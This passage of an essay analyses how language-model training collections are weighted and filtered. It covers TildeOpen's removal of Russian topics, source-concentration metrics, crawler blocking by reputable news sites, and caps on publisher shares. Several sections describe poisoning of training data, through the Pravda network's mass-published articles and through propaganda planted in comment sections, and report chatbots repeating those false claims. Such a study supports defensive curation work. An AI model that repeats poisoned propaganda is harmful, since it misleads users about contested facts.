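On their own initiative, they then sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 topic clusters and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

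The reason Bergmanis and colleagues give is a version of preference falsification. In Russia, public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and the law also restricts what people may say about LGBT rights. Russian text on these subjects therefore reflects what is safe to publish more than what people think. By contrast, the researchers say people can express a range of views in their other languages.

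I think the argument is sound as a reason to distrust the text, but deleting topics is a crude way to act on it.

An essay against the war by a Russian living in exile would fall into the same cluster as an article supporting it, and both would be deleted. Bergmanis and colleagues admit they may have lost social and cultural nuance from sources such as forums. They haven't tested the model for political bias, so nobody knows whether the deletions achieved their purpose.

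The filter also treats languages unequally. Serbian went through the site blocklists but not the topic filter. Yet according to Li and colleagues, state media supplied 7.0% of the Latin-script Serbian pages in FineWeb-2, one of TildeOpen's sources, compared with 1.0% of the Russian pages. Nearly all of the Serbian state media pages came from controlled outlets. The unequal treatment may be justified, since Russia's speech laws are harsh and state narratives spread well beyond official sites. But any developer who judges sources has to make such choices, and people in Belgrade, Riga and Moscow would probably choose differently.

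### Counting the sources that remain

One way to measure how far a collection depends on a few publishers is to calculate its effective number of sources:

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of the text that comes from source i. If 50 sources each supply 2%, N is 50. If one of them grows at the expense of the rest, N falls, even though there are still 50 names on the list.

Suppose five large publishers each supply 2% of a collection and ninety smaller sites each supply 1%. The squares of these shares add up to 0.011, so N is about 91. If a developer then weights the five publishers' text six times as heavily as the other sites' text, the publishers rise from 10% of the training text to 40%, or 8% each, and each small site falls to 0.67%. The squares then add up to 0.036, and N drops to about 28. All 95 sources are still in the collection, but it is as concentrated as one with about 28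 equal sources.

Real collections can be very concentrated before anyone adds weights. Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText, a public copy of the Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI used, and found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied about 1.5% each. The shares of the ten largest sites alone limit N to at most about 840.

N can also mislead because it counts websites, not independent sources. Suppose 30 of the 90 small sites in the example reprint the same government scripts. Counting them as 30 sources gives the original figure of 91, but counting them as one source with a 30% share gives about 10. Developers would need to group sites by owner or shared text before N meant much.

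### Models trained only on old print

Researchers have trained several models only on text from before a certain date. Much of that text is from books, which a publisher usually had to accept and a library had to keep until somebody scanned them. The models therefore give some idea of what a collection looks like when past publishers and libraries have chosen most of it.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained on 26.5 billion tokens from books published between 1880 and 1914. It imitated the style of the period much better than a modern model did, but its text made sense less reliably. For example, its photographic advice included the warning that "the exposure must not exceed one second at least", which sounds as confident as an edited manual but has no usable meaning.

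Larger models followed. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters, and compares it with others whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930. *Chronologic* (2026) measured the probability that various models assigned to authentic text from the past. Talkie-1930, whose training text ends in 1930, did best in every category. Some models trained mainly on recent text did worse than random guessing on longer answers, partly because they assigned higher probability to modern phrasing than to the authentic wording.

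These tests measure style and knowledge of the period, not whose opinions the models absorbed. Researchers could test that by asking Talkie-1930 about strikes, colonial rule or domestic service, and comparing its answers with letters, diaries and court testimony from the same years. Servants appear in many books from before 1914, but employers were much more likely than servants to have written those books.

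### Reputable publishers are blocking crawlers

A developer can give extra weight only to text it has, and the most reliable news sites are increasingly refusing to supply theirs. Sites use a file called robots.txt to specify which pages crawlers may collect. Crawlers don't have to follow it, but those of the main AI companies generally do.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% barred OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found a similar gap. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites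 had been 23% in September 2023.

Both studies used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the ratings were independent. But the training text shows signs of the same change. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that highly factual outlets' share of FineWeb fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the sharp rise after mid-2024 to independent outlets opting out of crawling.

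A quality filter might not detect the loss. The share of FineWeb text with high educational value, as measured by FineWeb-Edu, rose slightly from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

Weighting could restore the outlets' share but not their variety. To raise the share from 0.26% back to 0.46%, a developer would have to multiply the remaining outlets' text by about 1.8, which means repeating it. Developers can pay for access to some of the missing outlets. The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers but block its competitors', apparently because of licensing deals. A small developer may not be able to afford such a deal, so the same weighting rule could produce very different collections at different companies.

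### An unweighted crawl has favourites too

Leaving all text at its original weight isn't neutral, because it gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most pages. Someone who writes one careful post about a side effect counts for a thousandth as much as a site that generates a thousand posts of the same length.

Propaganda networks can exploit the extra weight given to published sources. Bergmanis and colleagues describe the pro-Russian Pravda network, which had over 190 websites when a French government agency exposed it in 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, apparently to influence language models more than human readers. In an audit by NewsGuard, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses.

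Leaked documents suggest similar plans elsewhere. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), describes a Russian agency's proposal to create about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The agency also planned imitations of Wikipedia, and at least three such sites went online before their hosting company blocked them.

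Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text planted in public comment sections can end up in training collections, so propagandists don't need their own sites.

The danger is greatest on subjects that nobody else has written about. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of their answers on contested subjects. Reporters Without Borders also found chatbots passing on material from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). GDI tested what models find when they search the web, so its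 results aren't direct evidence about training, but a gap in coverage would cause a similar problem in a training collection.

Weighting training text by accountability should work fairly well against the Pravda network, whose articles cost little to produce and have no author with a reputation to lose. It would work badly against a state newspaper, which has named editors and a large budget. A developer who adopted it would reduce propaganda from networks like Pravda but might increase propaganda from state newspapers.

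### Limits on the weights

Capping each publisher's share would reduce concentration. In the earlier example, limiting the five large publishers to 4% each would raise the effective number of sources from 28 to about 66 and still give each of the five twice its original share.

A cap on each website's share of a collection would not limit the total share of a network of sites. Under a 1% cap, 190 sites could each supply 0.1% and together supply 19%. The cap would have to apply to owners, or to groups of sites that share text. The word-matching method that Waight and colleagues used on CulturaX could find such groups, but it would also find newspapers that reprint the same Associated Press report, so somebody would still have to decide which kind of copying to limit.

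A developer who used several ratings would depend less on one organisation's opinion. Suppose three raters give a site 0.75, 0.70 and 0.03. The average is 0.49, but the median is 0.70 because one very low rating has little effect on it. But a low rating would have just as little effect if that rater had noticed something the others missed. And if all three raters come from the same country, they may overlook the same things.

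Applying a current rating to old pages can distort the result. The state-media dataset uses labels from 2025, the year the label for the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, changed from independent to controlled. Under the previous label, all American state-media pages in English would have counted as independent, whereas under the new one 58.3% count as controlled, including articles published years before the change.

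Credit for corrections would reward something closer to accountability to readers. Readers have a reason to trust an outlet that admits its mistakes, and a newspaper that can't contradict the government can't admit some of its mistakes. But outlets could easily earn credit by correcting misspelled names, and one that makes few errors would have little to correct. A more demanding test would be whether an outlet publishes accurate stories that embarrass its owner or main funder. This would distinguish an independent public broadcaster from a state mouthpiece better than counting editors would, but people who know the country would have to apply it.

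Developers could also publish the weights they give to sources. Ceron and colleagues argue for disclosing what training collections contain, and Gururangan and colleagues want developers to explain their selection criteria and test whose text they exclude. Outsiders can object to TildeOpen's removal of history from Russian text only because its developers disclosed it. But with full disclosure, propagandists would know which respected web addresses are worth buying. A developer could reduce that risk by keeping individual site scores private and publishing only each large owner's share of the training text, the effective number of sources in each language, and the reasons for any exclusions.
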